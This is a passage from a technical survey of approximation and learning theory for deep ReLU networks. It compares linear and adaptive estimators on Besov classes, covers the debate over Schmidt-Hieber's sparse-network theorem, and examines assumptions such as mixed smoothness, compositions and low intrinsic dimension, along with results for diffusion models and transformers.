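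A linear method's weights cannot depend on the outputs. If it keeps all the window averages, the noise in them adds up to a squared error of 10^(−3). If it predicts zero everywhere, it misses the spike, and the squared error is again 10^(−3), the spike's squared height times its width. Halving every average is the best compromise and gives half that error. Favouring some windows would increase the error for a spike in one of the others. For general n, every linear method has a worst-case error of order n^(−1/2) on spikes of width n^(−1/2).

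For methods that adapt to the outputs, the worst case is instead the pattern of small bumps from the lower bound. With a million examples, the pattern has 100 bumps, each 0.01 wide and about 0.01 high, and the squared error is about 10^(−4). The error falls at the rate n^(−2/3), and by Suzuki's theorem networks achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors. Constants aside, a linear method would need 100 million examples to match the error a network can reach with one million.

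Suzuki takes the general lower bound from work by Donoho and co-authors in 1998 and by Zhang and co-authors in 2002. For d = 1, uniformly distributed inputs and s > 1/p (or s = p = q = 1), the worst-case squared error of a linear estimator is at least of order

n^(−(2s − v)/(2s + 1 − v)), with v = 2/min(p, 2) − 1.

When p is 2 or more, v is zero and the gap disappears. Suzuki's summary table has min(p, 1) instead of min(p, 2), which looks like a misprint because his proposition and the text around it both put the threshold at 2.

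The gap also narrows as s increases. The table uses p = 1 and a million examples, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Smoothness s | Linear rate (at best) | Network rate | Linear error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−2/3) | 1 × 10^(−3) | 1 × 10^(−4) |
| 2 | n^(−3/4) | n^(−4/5) | 3.2 × 10^(−5) | 1.6 × 10^(−5) |
| 3 | n^(−5/6) | n^(−6/7) | 1.0 × 10^(−5) | 0.7 × 10^(−5) |

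At s = 3 the advantage is less than a factor of 1.5, and a slightly worse constant would cancel it. The theoretical case for networks over kernel methods in one dimension is therefore strong only for quite rough functions.

The functions do not have to jump, however, since the condition s > 1/p already makes them continuous. Suzuki attributes the gap to the shape of the class. If a linear method multiplies each wavelet coefficient by a fixed factor, its error depends linearly on the squared coefficients. Its worst-case error therefore stays the same if we enlarge the class to include every function whose squared coefficients are averages of those of functions in the class. For p below 2, this adds functions well outside the original class. For example, averaging the squared coefficients for spikes in all 1,000 windows gives a function with a spike about 0.03 high in every window, and its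 total variation is about 30 times that of a single original spike. The linear method's worst-case error is at least as large as its error on this function. Hayakawa and Suzuki, in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning*, find the same effect for a simple non-convex class and for functions with sparse wavelet coefficients.

Other methods also avoid the problem. Keeping the one window that stands out and setting the rest to zero is essentially wavelet thresholding, which Donoho and Johnstone showed in the 1990s can beat linear methods. Suzuki notes that wavelet shrinkage already attains the minimax rate for d = 1 and s > 1/p. His theorem extends this mainly by allowing any dimension and including the borderline case s = p = q = 1. Zhang and Wang (2022), in *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression*, list other classical methods that adjust to local roughness,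 including trend filtering and locally adaptive regression splines. On ordinary Besov classes, then, the theorem shows that deep networks match good nonlinear methods that are decades old.

### Jumps along surfaces

In two or more dimensions a function can jump along a whole curve or surface, as the brightness of an image does at the edge of an object. Besov spaces describe such functions poorly, and here there is a stronger case for networks. Imaizumi and Fukumizu (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively*, divide the cube into a fixed number of pieces. Inside each piece the function has Hölder smoothness β, and the boundaries between the pieces have smoothness γ (their paper calls it α). They prove that the best-fitting sparse ReLU network has a squared error of order

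max( n^(−2β/(2β + d)), n^(−γ/(γ + d − 1)) )

up to logarithms, and that no method can improve on this.

The first term is the usual error from learning the function inside the pieces, and the second is the error from locating the boundaries. A boundary is a surface that depends on d − 1 coordinates. If we divide those coordinates into cells of side h, smoothness γ leaves the boundary's position uncertain by about h^γ in each cell. We can locate the boundary more precisely only if some examples fall in the uncertain region, which has volume h^(d − 1 + γ) in each cell. Setting n times this volume equal to 1 gives h^γ = n^(−γ/(γ + d − 1)). This is also the squared error, because the function is wrong by a fixed amount on a region with total volume h^γ across all cells.

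The 2018 paper established that linear estimators do not achieve the optimal rate. A follow-up, *Advantage of Deep Neural Networks for Estimating Functions with Singularity on Hypersurfaces* (Imaizumi and Fukumizu, 2020), gives a lower bound of order n^(−γ/(2γ + d − 1)) on the error of any linear estimator. With d = 5 and β = γ = 2, the network rate is n^(−1/3) and the linear rate is at best n^(−1/4). For a million examples, these rates give errors of about 0.01 and 0.03.

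Networks do not always have the advantage. If d is greater than 2β, they have a faster rate only when

γ < 2β(d − 1)/(d − 2β),

in other words when the boundaries are rough compared with the function inside the pieces. Otherwise learning the inside is the bottleneck, and both kinds of method have the same rate. (The caption of the paper's phase diagram has this the wrong way round, but the derivation in the text is clear.)

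Imaizumi and Fukumizu also show that wavelets are suboptimal for these functions, although wavelet thresholding matches networks on Besov classes. In the plane, a curve crosses about 2^j of the wavelets on level j, and a wavelet method has to estimate a coefficient for each. Keeping the levels up to J adds about 2^J/n to the error through noise, and dropping the finer ones adds about 2^(−J), so the best choice of J gives a rate of n^(−1/2). If β and γ are both 2, a network reaches n^(−2/3). Imaizumi and Fukumizu report that curvelets, which are elongated waves designed for edges in images, also fall short of the optimal rate over the whole class.

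Imaizumi and Fukumizu attribute the advantage to the layered structure of networks. The first layers can compute a smooth function that is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, and a later layer can turn its sign into a jump, so the network has to learn only a smooth function and a step. Like Suzuki's theorem, their result is about the best-fitting network, and they deliberately leave the training algorithm out of the analysis.

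### What the proof assumes

Suzuki's result depends on several assumptions, and some are much more restrictive than others.

The most important assumption is that the learner finds the permitted network with the smallest training error. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, drops this assumption in a closely related setting and writes Δ for the expected optimisation error. If Δ is small compared with the statistical rate, the rate still holds. If Δ is larger, the final error lies between two constant multiples of Δ. Because Δ also appears in the lower bound, a better proof cannot remove it. A Bayesian average over networks does not require this search, and Imaizumi and Fukumizu prove the same rate for it on piecewise smooth functions, but computing that average is not straightforward either.

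The second assumption is the cap on nonzero weights. Suzuki's network is about N units wide, so a fully connected version would have on the order of N² weights per layer. The same proof would then give an estimation error of N²/n, and the rate would slow to n^(−s/(s + d)). For s = d = 1 this is n^(−1/2), and the proven advantage over linear methods would disappear.

The architecture also has to suit s, because the formula for N contains s and the degree of the splines must exceed it. With d = 1, a million examples and a function whose true smoothness is 1, the right choice is 100 bumps, which gives an error of about 10^(−4). A learner who believes that s is 3 would use only seven bumps and get an error of about 0.02. One who believes that s is 1/2 would use 1,000 bumps and get an error of about 10^(−3), no better than a linear method's.

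Suzuki's networks are "adaptive" in the sense that they can place narrow bumps where f is rough and wide ones elsewhere, even when the rough places are not known in advance. They do not adapt to an unknown smoothness s, and Zhang and Wang criticise the need to calibrate the width, depth and sparsity to the Besov class. Some wavelet methods adapt to both local roughness and unknown s. Schmidt-Hieber thinks it conceivable that networks could do the same with a penalty on the number of nonzero weights, but leaves the question open. Zhang and Wang replace the sparsity cap with weight decay, for a special architecture.

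The remaining conditions are more technical:

- The weights must be bounded, because the grid argument fails if they can be arbitrarily large. The bound enters only through a logarithm, so it can grow like a power of n without changing the exponent.
- The target and the network's outputs must be bounded. Otherwise a network could fit the examples and take huge values between them, and a small training error would guarantee little about new inputs. If s is below d/p, a Besov space contains unbounded functions, and the theorem excludes these.
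- The inputs must have a bounded density. The approximation theorem controls the error averaged evenly over the cube, which is not much help if most of the inputs cluster where the approximation is bad. Inputs that lie on a lower-dimensional surface have no density at all, so the theorem does not cover them.
- The noise must be Gaussian with a fixed variance. The proof uses this to control the largest of M noise terms, and with heavier tails a few extreme outputs could determine which network fits best. Exact normality is probably unnecessary. Kohler and Langer, whose theorem comes up below, need only that the outputs have tails about as light as a Gaussian's.

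The theorem also requires s > d(1/p − 1/2)+. When p is at least 2, this means only that s must be positive. When p = 1, where networks have the clearest advantage over linear methods, s must exceed d/2, so with 100 inputs the theorem covers only functions of smoothness above 50.

### The debate over sparse networks

Suzuki's proof borrows a key lemma from Schmidt-Hieber, after repairing what he calls technical flaws in its proof. Schmidt-Hieber's own theorem concerns functions built by composing simpler ones, and shows that sparse ReLU networks learn them at nearly the minimax rate. His paper came out in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2020, together with four comments, each titled *Discussion of* the paper, and a reply. The exchange is a good guide to how far such theorems explain practice. (In 2023 Schmidt-Hieber and Vu, in a *Correction to* the paper, changed the theorem's condition on depth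 and clarified what its constants depend on. The rate stands.)

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) raise three objections, the first about sparsity. The theorem requires fewer nonzero weights than training examples, so they examined VGG-19, an image classifier with about 143 million weights, trained on 1.2 million images. The weights in its first fully connected layer have a nearly Gaussian distribution, with no sign that most of them are zero.

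Their second objection concerns the constants. For a sum of d functions of one variable each, the theorem gives a rate whose exponent doesn't depend on d. But they found that the proof needs n to be much larger than d^d, which is ten billion for d = 10. They add that this is a weakness of the proof, because other arguments handle such sums without the condition.

The third objection is about computation, and they support it with an experiment. They chose two functions of 500 inputs, each applying a smooth curve to one weighted sum of the inputs. According to the theory, both should be about equally easy to learn, with an error close to 1/n. One curve was a rescaled tanh, and the other was a combination of powers of tanh with no component along polynomials of degree four or less. They used stochastic gradient descent to train fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers of 100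 units on 75,000 to 250,000 noise-free examples. The networks learned the first function from relatively few examples but had difficulty with the second at every depth.

Schmidt-Hieber (2020) fully answers the second objection in his *Rejoinder*. He builds a separate network for each of the d functions and adds up their outputs, which reduces the dependence on d to a factor of d.

His answer on sparsity is weaker. He cites work on pruning, which removes about 90% of the weights in fully connected layers without loss of performance. But VGG-19 has about 123 million weights in those layers, so pruning would still leave ten times as many weights as training images. Pruning shows that trained networks contain redundant weights, but it does not bring VGG-19 within the range of the theorem.

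He also questions the main alternative explanation, that gradient descent itself keeps the network simple even when it fits every example exactly. He conjectures that this is not enough when the outputs are noisy. For one input and a simplified network with a single hidden layer, he argues that gradient descent ends up close to the natural cubic spline through all the data points. This curve follows the noise, so wherever several neighbouring outputs happen to lie on the same side of f, the curve does too, and more data do not prevent this. He expects the same of deep networks but does not prove it. If he is right, noisy regression needs some further form of regularisation, though not necessarily sparsity.

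In response to the experiment, he cites simulations in which deep networks came close to the theoretical bounds on regression problems, and says that, with careful initialisation, training can find even the multiplication network from his proof. This does not really answer Ghorbani and colleagues, who found that the usual training method performed differently on the two functions, although the theorem treats them alike. Their result does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers only sparse networks that come close to the smallest training error.

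Shamir (2020) also doubts that the statistics can be separated from the algorithm. Schmidt-Hieber replies that his theorem applies to any method that returns a sparse network, with Δ measuring the method's quality, but he concedes that this shifts the difficulty to estimating Δ. Shamir also observes that object recognition seems to need far fewer examples than the theory suggests. Schmidt-Hieber replies that the labels in such tasks are nearly always correct, so there is hardly any noise to average out, and that much faster rates are possible if the classes are also well separated. This explanation is sensible, but it means that the regression rates do not describe the image classifiers that people most want to understand.

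Kutyniok (2020) organises her comment around expressivity, optimisation and generalisation, which correspond roughly to the three sources of error. According to the *Rejoinder*, she and Shamir disagree about which target functions to study. She wants function classes defined independently of the method, while he prefers classes made up of neural networks. Schmidt-Hieber sees merit in both, and points out that only a method-independent class, such as a Hölder space, lets us compare networks with other methods. The same argument applies to Besov spaces.

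In the remaining comment, Kohler and Langer state a theorem without the sparsity condition, so the number of nonzero weights is not capped. It covers fully connected ReLU networks whose width stays fixed while their depth grows with n. For a function of d variables with Hölder smoothness s of at least 1, the depth is of order n^(d/(2(2s + d))), and the best-fitting network has the usual rate n^(−2s/(2s + d)), up to logarithmic factors.

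The doubled approximation exponent helps to explain why this works. At fixed width, a network of depth L has a squared approximation error of about L^(−4s/d). Its VC dimension, which replaces the number of nonzero weights in this argument, is about L². Setting L^(−4s/d) equal to L²/n gives Kohler and Langer's depth and the familiar rate. The approximation error of very deep networks falls faster with size, but their capacity to fit noise also grows faster, so their total error does not fall any faster with more data.

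Schmidt-Hieber objects that networks this deep and narrow are unlike those used in practice, and that their weights depend discontinuously on f, which may make training unstable. The stability objection seems sound. Numerical precision is less of a problem here than for approximation alone. For s = d = 1 and a million examples, the target squared error is about 10^(−4). The digit construction reaches it with about ten three-valued digits per weight, which fit easily into an ordinary floating-point number.

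For Besov classes, *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions* credits the corresponding result to a 2025 paper by Yang, which obtains the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors with fully connected networks. The theory therefore no longer has to assume sparsity. The need to know s is harder to avoid, since Kohler and Langer's formula for the depth still contains it. Their theorem, like Suzuki's, also applies to the network with the smallest training error.

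## Assumptions that make high-dimensional inputs tractable

With s = 2 and d = 1,000, the exponent 2s/(2s + d) in the minimax rate is about 0.004. At this rate, going from one example to a million reduces the squared error by only 5%, and a tenfold reduction takes 10^251 times as many examples. Even a colour image of 20 by 20 pixels has 1,200 inputs. No method can beat this rate, so if networks learn from images, the functions they learn must belong to a much smaller class than a Besov ball with s = 2.

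Most proposals for a smaller class put further conditions on the target function. One puts conditions on the inputs instead.

### Mixed smoothness

An ordinary smoothness condition bounds derivatives up to a given total order. With two inputs and order 2, the highest derivatives it bounds are second-order ones such as ∂²f/∂x1∂x2. Mixed smoothness applies the limit to each coordinate separately, so order 2 also requires a bound on the fourth-order derivative ∂⁴f/∂x1²∂x2². For fractional smoothness s, Suzuki replaces the derivatives with differences taken in several coordinates at once and imposes the condition for every subset of the coordinates.

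The benefit comes from the sparse grid, a technique that Smolyak published in 1963. It uses bumps that can have a different width in each direction, with width 2^(−ki) in direction i, where ki is called the level. Under mixed smoothness s, the contribution of such a bump shrinks like 2^(−s(k1 + … + kd)), so bumps that are narrow in many directions at once contribute little. Keeping only the bumps whose levels add up to at most K gives an error of about 2^(−sK). With ten inputs and K = 10, about 95 million bumps have levels that add up to exactly ten. A full grid with the same finest width would need about 10^30 bumps.

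Suzuki builds a network that imitates this method and obtains a squared error of order

n^(−2s/(2s + 1)) · (log n)^(2(d − 1)(s + u)/(2s + 1)) · (log n)².

The number u depends on p and q. It is zero if p ≥ 2 and q ≤ 1, or if p < 2 and q ≤ 2.

The dimension no longer appears in the exponent of n, but it does appear in the exponent of log n. Take d = 1,000, s = 1, u = 0 and a million examples. The first factor is 10^(−4). The second is log n, about 13.8, raised to the power 666, which is about 10^759. Their product is about 10^755, even without the final (log n)². Suzuki clips the predictions at a fixed level F, so the squared error can never exceed 4F² and a bound of 10^755 is uninformative. The bound would drop below 1 only with around 10^4000 examples. Even with ten inputs and a million examples, the product of the first two factors is about 700.

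Suzuki's lower bound shows that for some choices of the indices, such as p below 2 with q = 2, the worst-case error of every method includes the same d-dependent power of log n when n is large enough, so a better proof could not remove the logarithms altogether.

He also gives a second bound, which for u = 0 is

n^(−2s/(2s + 1 + log2 e)) · (log n)²,

where log2 e is about 1.44. With s = 1 the exponent is 0.45, and a million examples give 0.38 before constants. The exponent no longer contains d, but the constant does. To arrive at this formula, one has to bound the number of ways the levels can add up to K by a constant times e^K. In Suzuki's expression for that number, the constant can be as large as e^(d−1), which is 10^434 for a thousand inputs.

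A direct count is less extreme but still discouraging. With a thousand inputs and K = 1, there are 1,000 combinations of levels and about 2,000 bumps. With K = 2, there are 500,500 combinations and about two million bumps, which is more than the million examples available. The examples can therefore support only K = 1, which leaves a squared approximation error of around 1/4.

In *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions*, Yang and Fan improve the approximation rate to (WL)^(−2s), up to logarithms, for fully connected networks of width W and depth L. Their bound on the learning error has the same main exponent as Suzuki's and no longer requires sparse weights. But the bound also includes log n raised to a power of about 4d, which is roughly 4,000 in the example.

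Suzuki's examples of functions that satisfy the condition are additive models, in which f is a sum of functions of one input each, and sums of products of such functions. An additive model describes image recognition poorly, because a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it. With a thousand inputs and s = 1, the condition involves a derivative taken once in each of the thousand coordinates, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that on data. In *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness*, Suzuki and Nitanda (2019) call the assumption strong and the logarithmic term "not negligible", and propose a different assumption.

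### Smoothness that depends on direction

Suzuki and Nitanda give each direction j its own smoothness s_j. Their definition allows shifts of up to 2^(−k/s_j) in direction j and requires the modulus of smoothness to fall like 2^(−k) as k grows. In a direction with large s_j, even quite long shifts must change the function very little. The rates depend on a single number, the mean smoothness s̃, defined by

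1/s̃ = 1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + … + 1/s_d.

Sparse ReLU networks with N bumps have approximation error of order N^(−s̃). With n examples, the best-fitting network has squared error of order n^(−2s̃/(2s̃ + 1)), up to a factor of (log n)³, and no method can improve on the exponent. If all the s_j equal s, then s̃ = s/d and the formula reduces to the ordinary Besov rate.

Suppose a function of 1,000 inputs has smoothness 2 in ten directions and smoothness 1,000 in the other 990. The reciprocals of these smoothness values sum to 10/2 + 990/1,000 = 5.99, so s̃ is about 0.167 and the exponent is 0.25. The table shows how much the exponent depends on the smoothness in the 990 directions.

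| Smoothness in the other 990 directions | Mean smoothness | Exponent | Growth in n that cuts the squared error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 10^251 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 10^53 |
| 100 | 0.067 | 0.118 | 3 × 10^8 |
| 1,000 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 10,000 |
| No dependence at all | 0.200 | 0.286 | 3,200 |

Even a smoothness of 10, which is high by most standards, barely helps here. For the assumption to help, the function must be nearly flat in all but a few directions, which is close to assuming that only those few directions matter.

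The constants are again a problem, because the degree of the splines must exceed the largest s_j. For smoothness 1,000, Suzuki and Nitanda's formula gives a subnetwork about six billion units wide for a single bump. A learner could use splines of lower degree, but the theorem would then apply only with smaller values of s_j in the smoothest directions. The theorem also requires s̃ > 1/p − 1/2, which in the example means p above about 1.5. This excludes p = 1, where the case for networks over linear methods was strongest.

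The special directions need not be the coordinate axes. Suzuki and Nitanda also allow functions of the form h(Ax + b), where the matrix A is unknown, because the first layer of a network can learn it. For a function that varies along one unknown direction, with p = 1 and smoothness s above 1, networks have the rate n^(−2s/(2s + 1)), while no linear estimator has a faster rate than n^(−(2s + d)/(2s + 2d)). With s = 2 and d = 1,000, the exponents are 0.8 and about 0.5. The bound for linear estimators only approaches n^(−1/2) as d grows, so it does not establish Suzuki and Nitanda's conclusion that these estimators suffer significantly from the curse of dimensionality. Kernel methods, which are linear estimators, may well be much slower than n^(−1/2).

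Suzuki and Nitanda also partly answer the complaint that the architecture must suit an unknown smoothness. They say that cross-validation, which compares candidate architectures on examples held back from training, can choose the network's size, though the error bound then gains another factor of log n.

Yang and Fan prove an approximation error of order (WL)^(−2s̃) for fully connected networks, which is optimal up to logarithms. In the example with s̃ = 0.167, halving the approximation error takes 64 times as many bumps, but only eight times the depth if the width is fixed. The number of examples needed does not improve, as with ordinary Besov classes. Yang and Fan warn that the constant in their bound may grow exponentially with d.

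The evidence for direction-dependent smoothness in images is mostly an appeal to invariance. Suzuki and Nitanda point out that an image classifier should give the same answer when the object moves slightly, and that practitioners exploit this by adding shifted copies of images to the training data. Their argument is plausible, but they do not estimate s_j for any dataset. Shifting a picture one pixel to the right also changes each pixel by an amount that depends on the picture, so a shift is not a fixed direction in pixel space, and no matrix A can line up all shifts with one set of axes. Describing this invariance takes a nonlinear change of coordinates followed by a second function.

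### Compositions of simpler functions

Schmidt-Hieber assumes that the target function is a chain of functions g_0, g_1, …, g_q, each applied to the output of the one before. Every component of g_i depends on at most t_i variables and has Hölder smoothness β_i. The target function may have thousands of inputs as long as each component uses only a few variables.

An error made early in the chain passes through all the later functions. If a later function has smoothness of at least 1, it multiplies a small error by at most a constant. If its smoothness β is below 1, it can turn an error of ε into one of about ε^β. Schmidt-Hieber therefore defines the effective smoothness of step i as

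β_i* = β_i · min(β_(i+1), 1) · … · min(β_q, 1),

and proves that the rate is the slowest of the rates n^(−2β_i*/(2β_i* + t_i)) over all steps.

For example, a function might combine 1,024 inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on for ten levels, using component functions that each have smoothness 2. Every t_i is 2, so the rate is n^(−2/3), compared with about n^(−0.004) for a general function of the same inputs with smoothness 2. If the last component has smoothness only 1/2, the effective smoothness of all the earlier ones falls from 2 to 1, and the last component limits the rate to n^(−1/3).

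No method can improve on these rates, as long as each step combines no more variables than any earlier stage supplies. The upper bound has an extra factor of (log n)³, which is about 2,600 for a million training examples and would nearly cancel the gain in the example. Schmidt-Hieber thinks the extra logarithms probably come from the proof rather than the problem. The constants also depend on the dimensions, as Ghorbani and colleagues objected.

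The advantage of networks over wavelets is clearer for compositions of functions than for ordinary Besov classes. Schmidt-Hieber considers functions of the form h(x1 + … + xd), where h has smoothness α. Networks learn them at the rate n^(−2α/(2α + 1)), up to logarithmic factors. He proves that estimators built from products of one-dimensional wavelets cannot do better than n^(−2α/(2α + d)). With α = 1 and d = 1,000, these rates are about n^(−0.67) and n^(−0.002). The wavelets follow the coordinate axes, while the function varies along a diagonal, so they need a huge number of coefficients to represent it.

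Suzuki and Nitanda extend the result to chains of functions with direction-dependent Besov smoothness, replacing min(β, 1) with min(s_min − 1/p, 1), where s_min is the smallest smoothness across all directions. Yang and Fan prove a similar result without sparse weights, though their upper and lower bounds match only when p is infinite at every step of the chain.

Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024), in *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, study compositions of functions in which the first function reduces the number of variables. Their main example is symmetry. For instance, a function that does not change when its input rotates depends only on the squared length of the input, so it has the form h(g(x)) with g(x) = x1² + … + xd². The inner function g is easy to learn despite its many inputs because it is infinitely differentiable. The outer function h can be rough and still be easy to learn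 because it has only one input. If the symmetry were known in advance, one could fix g and learn only h, but a network without the symmetry built in has to learn both.

Ignoring constants, the rate in their analysis is the slower of

n^(−2ν_g/(2ν_g + d)) and n^(−2ν_h/(2ν_h + m)),

where ν_g and ν_h are the smoothness of the two functions and m is the number of variables that g passes to h. The inner function still has d inputs. With d = 1,000, an exponent of 1/2 therefore requires ν_g = 500. The squared length meets this condition easily, but a general feature extractor that uses every pixel might not. Schmidt-Hieber's pairwise chain has no such requirement because each step sees only two numbers.

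Jacot and colleagues do not limit the number of nonzero weights. They chain shallow networks that are very wide inside but pass only a few numbers to one another. Their bound depends on the size of the weights and on how much each shallow network can stretch distances, so adding units does not weaken it. But the guaranteed rate is slower. They have to add 3 to the number of inputs of each function, and the rate is never faster than n^(−1/2).

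One test of the theory used random functions h(g(x)), where g maps 15 inputs to 3 intermediate variables and h maps those to 20 outputs. When g had smoothness 8 and h had smoothness 2, the formula with the cap at 1/2 predicted an exponent of 1/2, compared with 0.21 for a method that treats h(g(x)) as a single function of smoothness 2. The test error of deep networks fell faster with n than that of kernel methods or shallow networks. Across a range of smoothness values, deep networks had the largest advantage over shallow ones when h was harder to learn than g. The results seemed to fit the cap at 1/2 but not the added 3, though the estimated exponents were too noisy to settle either point.

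These experiments are good evidence that ordinary training can exploit a composition when one exists, but they do not show that natural data have one. Jacot and colleagues also computed their bound for networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and WESAD (readings from wearable sensors). The bound was too large by a factor of roughly 10^7, although it fell with n at about the same rate as the test error. But they computed it from the trained networks' weights, so the similar rates do not show whether the digits have a compositional structure.

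The theorem requires infinite width and the global minimum of a penalised training error. Jacot and colleagues note that finding this minimum is NP-hard even for shallow networks. Their penalty also includes the stretching factors, which are hard to compute, so in the experiments they used plain weight decay and suggested that large learning rates limit the stretching.

Schmidt-Hieber calls it only "conceivable" that many problems on which networks do well have a hidden hierarchy with small t_i. The idea is attractive for images, since edges form shapes and shapes form objects, and sentences have a similar structure of words and phrases. But every function is trivially a one-step composition with t = d, so the assumption has content only if t is small and the functions are smooth. None of these papers estimates t or the smoothness for images or text.

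### Inputs near a low-dimensional surface

The remaining proposal assumes that the inputs fill only a small part of the cube, and adds no assumption about the target function. Photographs, for example, might occupy a thin, curved set within the space of all pixel arrays, most of which look like static. Suzuki's theorem does not cover such inputs.

Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measure the size of the set by its Minkowski dimension. A set has dimension d* if covering it with cubes of side ε takes about ε^(−d*) of them. A smooth curve has dimension 1. The Koch curve, a jagged fractal in the plane, has dimension log 4/log 3, or about 1.26. They prove that for a target function of Hölder smoothness β, the best-fitting network has a squared error of order

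n^(−2β/(2β + d*)),

up to logarithms, for any d* above the Minkowski dimension of the inputs. The number of pixels does not appear in the exponent, and the rate is minimax.

Nakada and Imaizumi's construction, like Yarotsky's, uses a local Taylor polynomial on each small cube, but only about ε^(−d*) of the cubes contain any data. To keep the errors of overlapping pieces from adding up, they sort the cubes into groups whose members lie well apart, sum the pieces within each group, and take the maximum over the groups. The number of groups depends only on the number of input variables, so a fixed depth is enough.

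*Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), by Minshuo Chen and co-authors, obtains the same kind of rate for inputs on a manifold, which is a smooth surface. Chen and co-authors write that manifold dimension and Minkowski dimension are different notions and that neither implies the other. But Nakada and Imaizumi prove that every d*-dimensional manifold in the cube has Minkowski dimension at most d*, which would make their Minkowski assumption the more general one. They appear to be right, since this is a standard fact for smooth surfaces of finite extent.

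This is the only proposal supported by measurements. Nakada and Imaizumi applied three dimension estimators to 30,000 images from MNIST and 30,000 from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

| Dataset | Pixels | Local principal components | Maximum likelihood | Simplex skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 37 | 13 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 9 | 26 | 28 |

All the estimates of intrinsic dimension are far below the number of pixels, but they disagree. One estimator gives photographs a quarter of the dimension of handwritten digits, and another gives them twice the dimension. The estimates also describe the data only at coarse scales, whereas the definition of Minkowski dimension concerns arbitrarily small cubes. A regular grid of 30,000 points in a 30-dimensional cube would have fewer than two points per direction.

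Even if the intrinsic dimension is 30, the problem remains hard. With β = 2 the exponent is 0.12, so a tenfold reduction in squared error takes about 300 million times as many examples. To reach an exponent of 1/2, the function would need smoothness 15. Low intrinsic dimension therefore explains only part of why learning is tractable, and some further structure in the target function must explain the rest.

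The constant could also be very large. Nakada and Imaizumi say that it depends polynomially on the number of inputs D, but the power of D is larger than d*, and their upper bound on the network's size contains the factor D^(d*). For D = 1,000 and d* = 30, this factor is 10^90. The true constant may be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Suzuki and Nitanda object that real data are noisy, and that any noise in all directions destroys the low dimension. This criticism of the theorem is correct, since the Minkowski dimension of a slightly thickened curve in the plane is 2. The criticism matters less for realistic sample sizes. With a million examples, β = 2 and d* = 30, the best cube size is n^(−1/34), or about 0.67 of the width of the whole input space. Noise of 1% would be negligible at that scale. Cubes this large also suggest that a million examples are too few for the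 asymptotic rate to mean much. Chen and co-authors describe another way to allow for noise, due to Cloninger and Klock, in which the inputs lie near a manifold and the target function depends only on their projection onto it.

Suzuki and Nitanda solve this by combining the assumptions. The inputs can fill the whole cube if the target function varies along the surface but is almost constant in the directions leading away from it. The target function is then a map to curved coordinates followed by a function with direction-dependent smoothness.

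Low intrinsic dimension explains less about why networks outperform other methods, because kernel methods and Gaussian process regression also adapt to the dimension of a smooth manifold, as Nakada and Imaizumi acknowledge. They claim an advantage for networks because the network result also covers rougher sets, such as fractals, but it is unclear whether image data require this generality.

### From regression to current architectures

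The theorems so far concern fully connected or sparse networks that predict a number. Taiji Suzuki's collaborators have applied the same method to models closer to those used in practice.

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To do this, a network must learn the score, the gradient of the logarithm of the data's probability density after a given amount of noise. *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki, 2023) assumes that the data density lies in a Besov space. Adding Gaussian noise blurs each spline bump in the density's expansion, and a network can approximate the blurred bumps and combine them into the score. The paper also assumes that the density stays above a positive constant on the cube, because the score has the density in its denominator.

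If training minimises the error in a diffusion model's score, the total variation distance between the generated and true distributions is of order n^(−s/(2s + d)), up to logarithms. This is nearly the minimax rate, so diffusion models do about as well as the best density estimators. But with s = 2 and d = 1,000 the rate is only about n^(−0.002), so the theorem does not explain why diffusion models work on images. To address this, Oko and co-authors analyse data on a low-dimensional plane, where the plane's dimension replaces d in the rate. Assuming that data lie on a flat plane is much stronger than assuming that they lie on a curved surface, and images do not lie on a plane. Yang and Fan (May 2026) name diffusion models as another possible application of their approximation bounds.

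Transformers, the networks behind current language models, take a sequence of vectors and use attention to select which positions to combine. Takakura and Suzuki (2023), in *Approximation and Estimation Ability of Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Functions with Infinite Dimensional Input*, let the sequence be infinitely long, which makes any rate with the number of inputs in the exponent useless. They assume direction-dependent smoothness, meaning that the output is sensitive to a few features and less and less sensitive to the rest. The rate then depends on the smoothness and not on the length. They also let the important positions change from one input to the next, and show that transformers can still achieve a similar rate because attention can find those positions.

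Assuming that the important directions vary with the input seems to describe text better than assuming they are fixed, since the word that determines a sentence's meaning can appear almost anywhere. But text consists of discrete symbols, and smoothness is defined only on the vectors that represent them. A language model learns those vectors during training, so the smoothness of the target function depends partly on the model.

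In in-context learning, a trained model receives a few solved examples in its input and predicts the next answer without changing its weights. *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners* (Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki, 2024) analyses a deep network followed by a single linear attention layer. During pretraining on many regression tasks, the deep network learns basis functions that suit the tasks. The attention layer then uses the n examples in the prompt to estimate their coefficients. With enough pretraining tasks, the error on a new task from a Besov class falls at the minimax rate in n.

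After pretraining, the model's prediction is linear in the outputs given in the prompt, so the model is a linear estimator and cannot reach the minimax rate over Besov classes with p below 2. Real transformers have many layers of nonlinear attention, so this restriction does not apply to them. A proof of optimal in-context learning for unevenly smooth functions would have to use that nonlinearity.

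## What no method can learn from finitely many samples

A small deep network can represent the sawtooth sum F, even though F is very rough, but this does not show that such a function can be learned from data. To study learning, researchers define a class of functions by how well networks approximate them, and ask how well any method could recover a member of the class from samples. Even the best possible method does far worse than the approximation rates suggest, and researchers call this difference the theory-to-practice gap.

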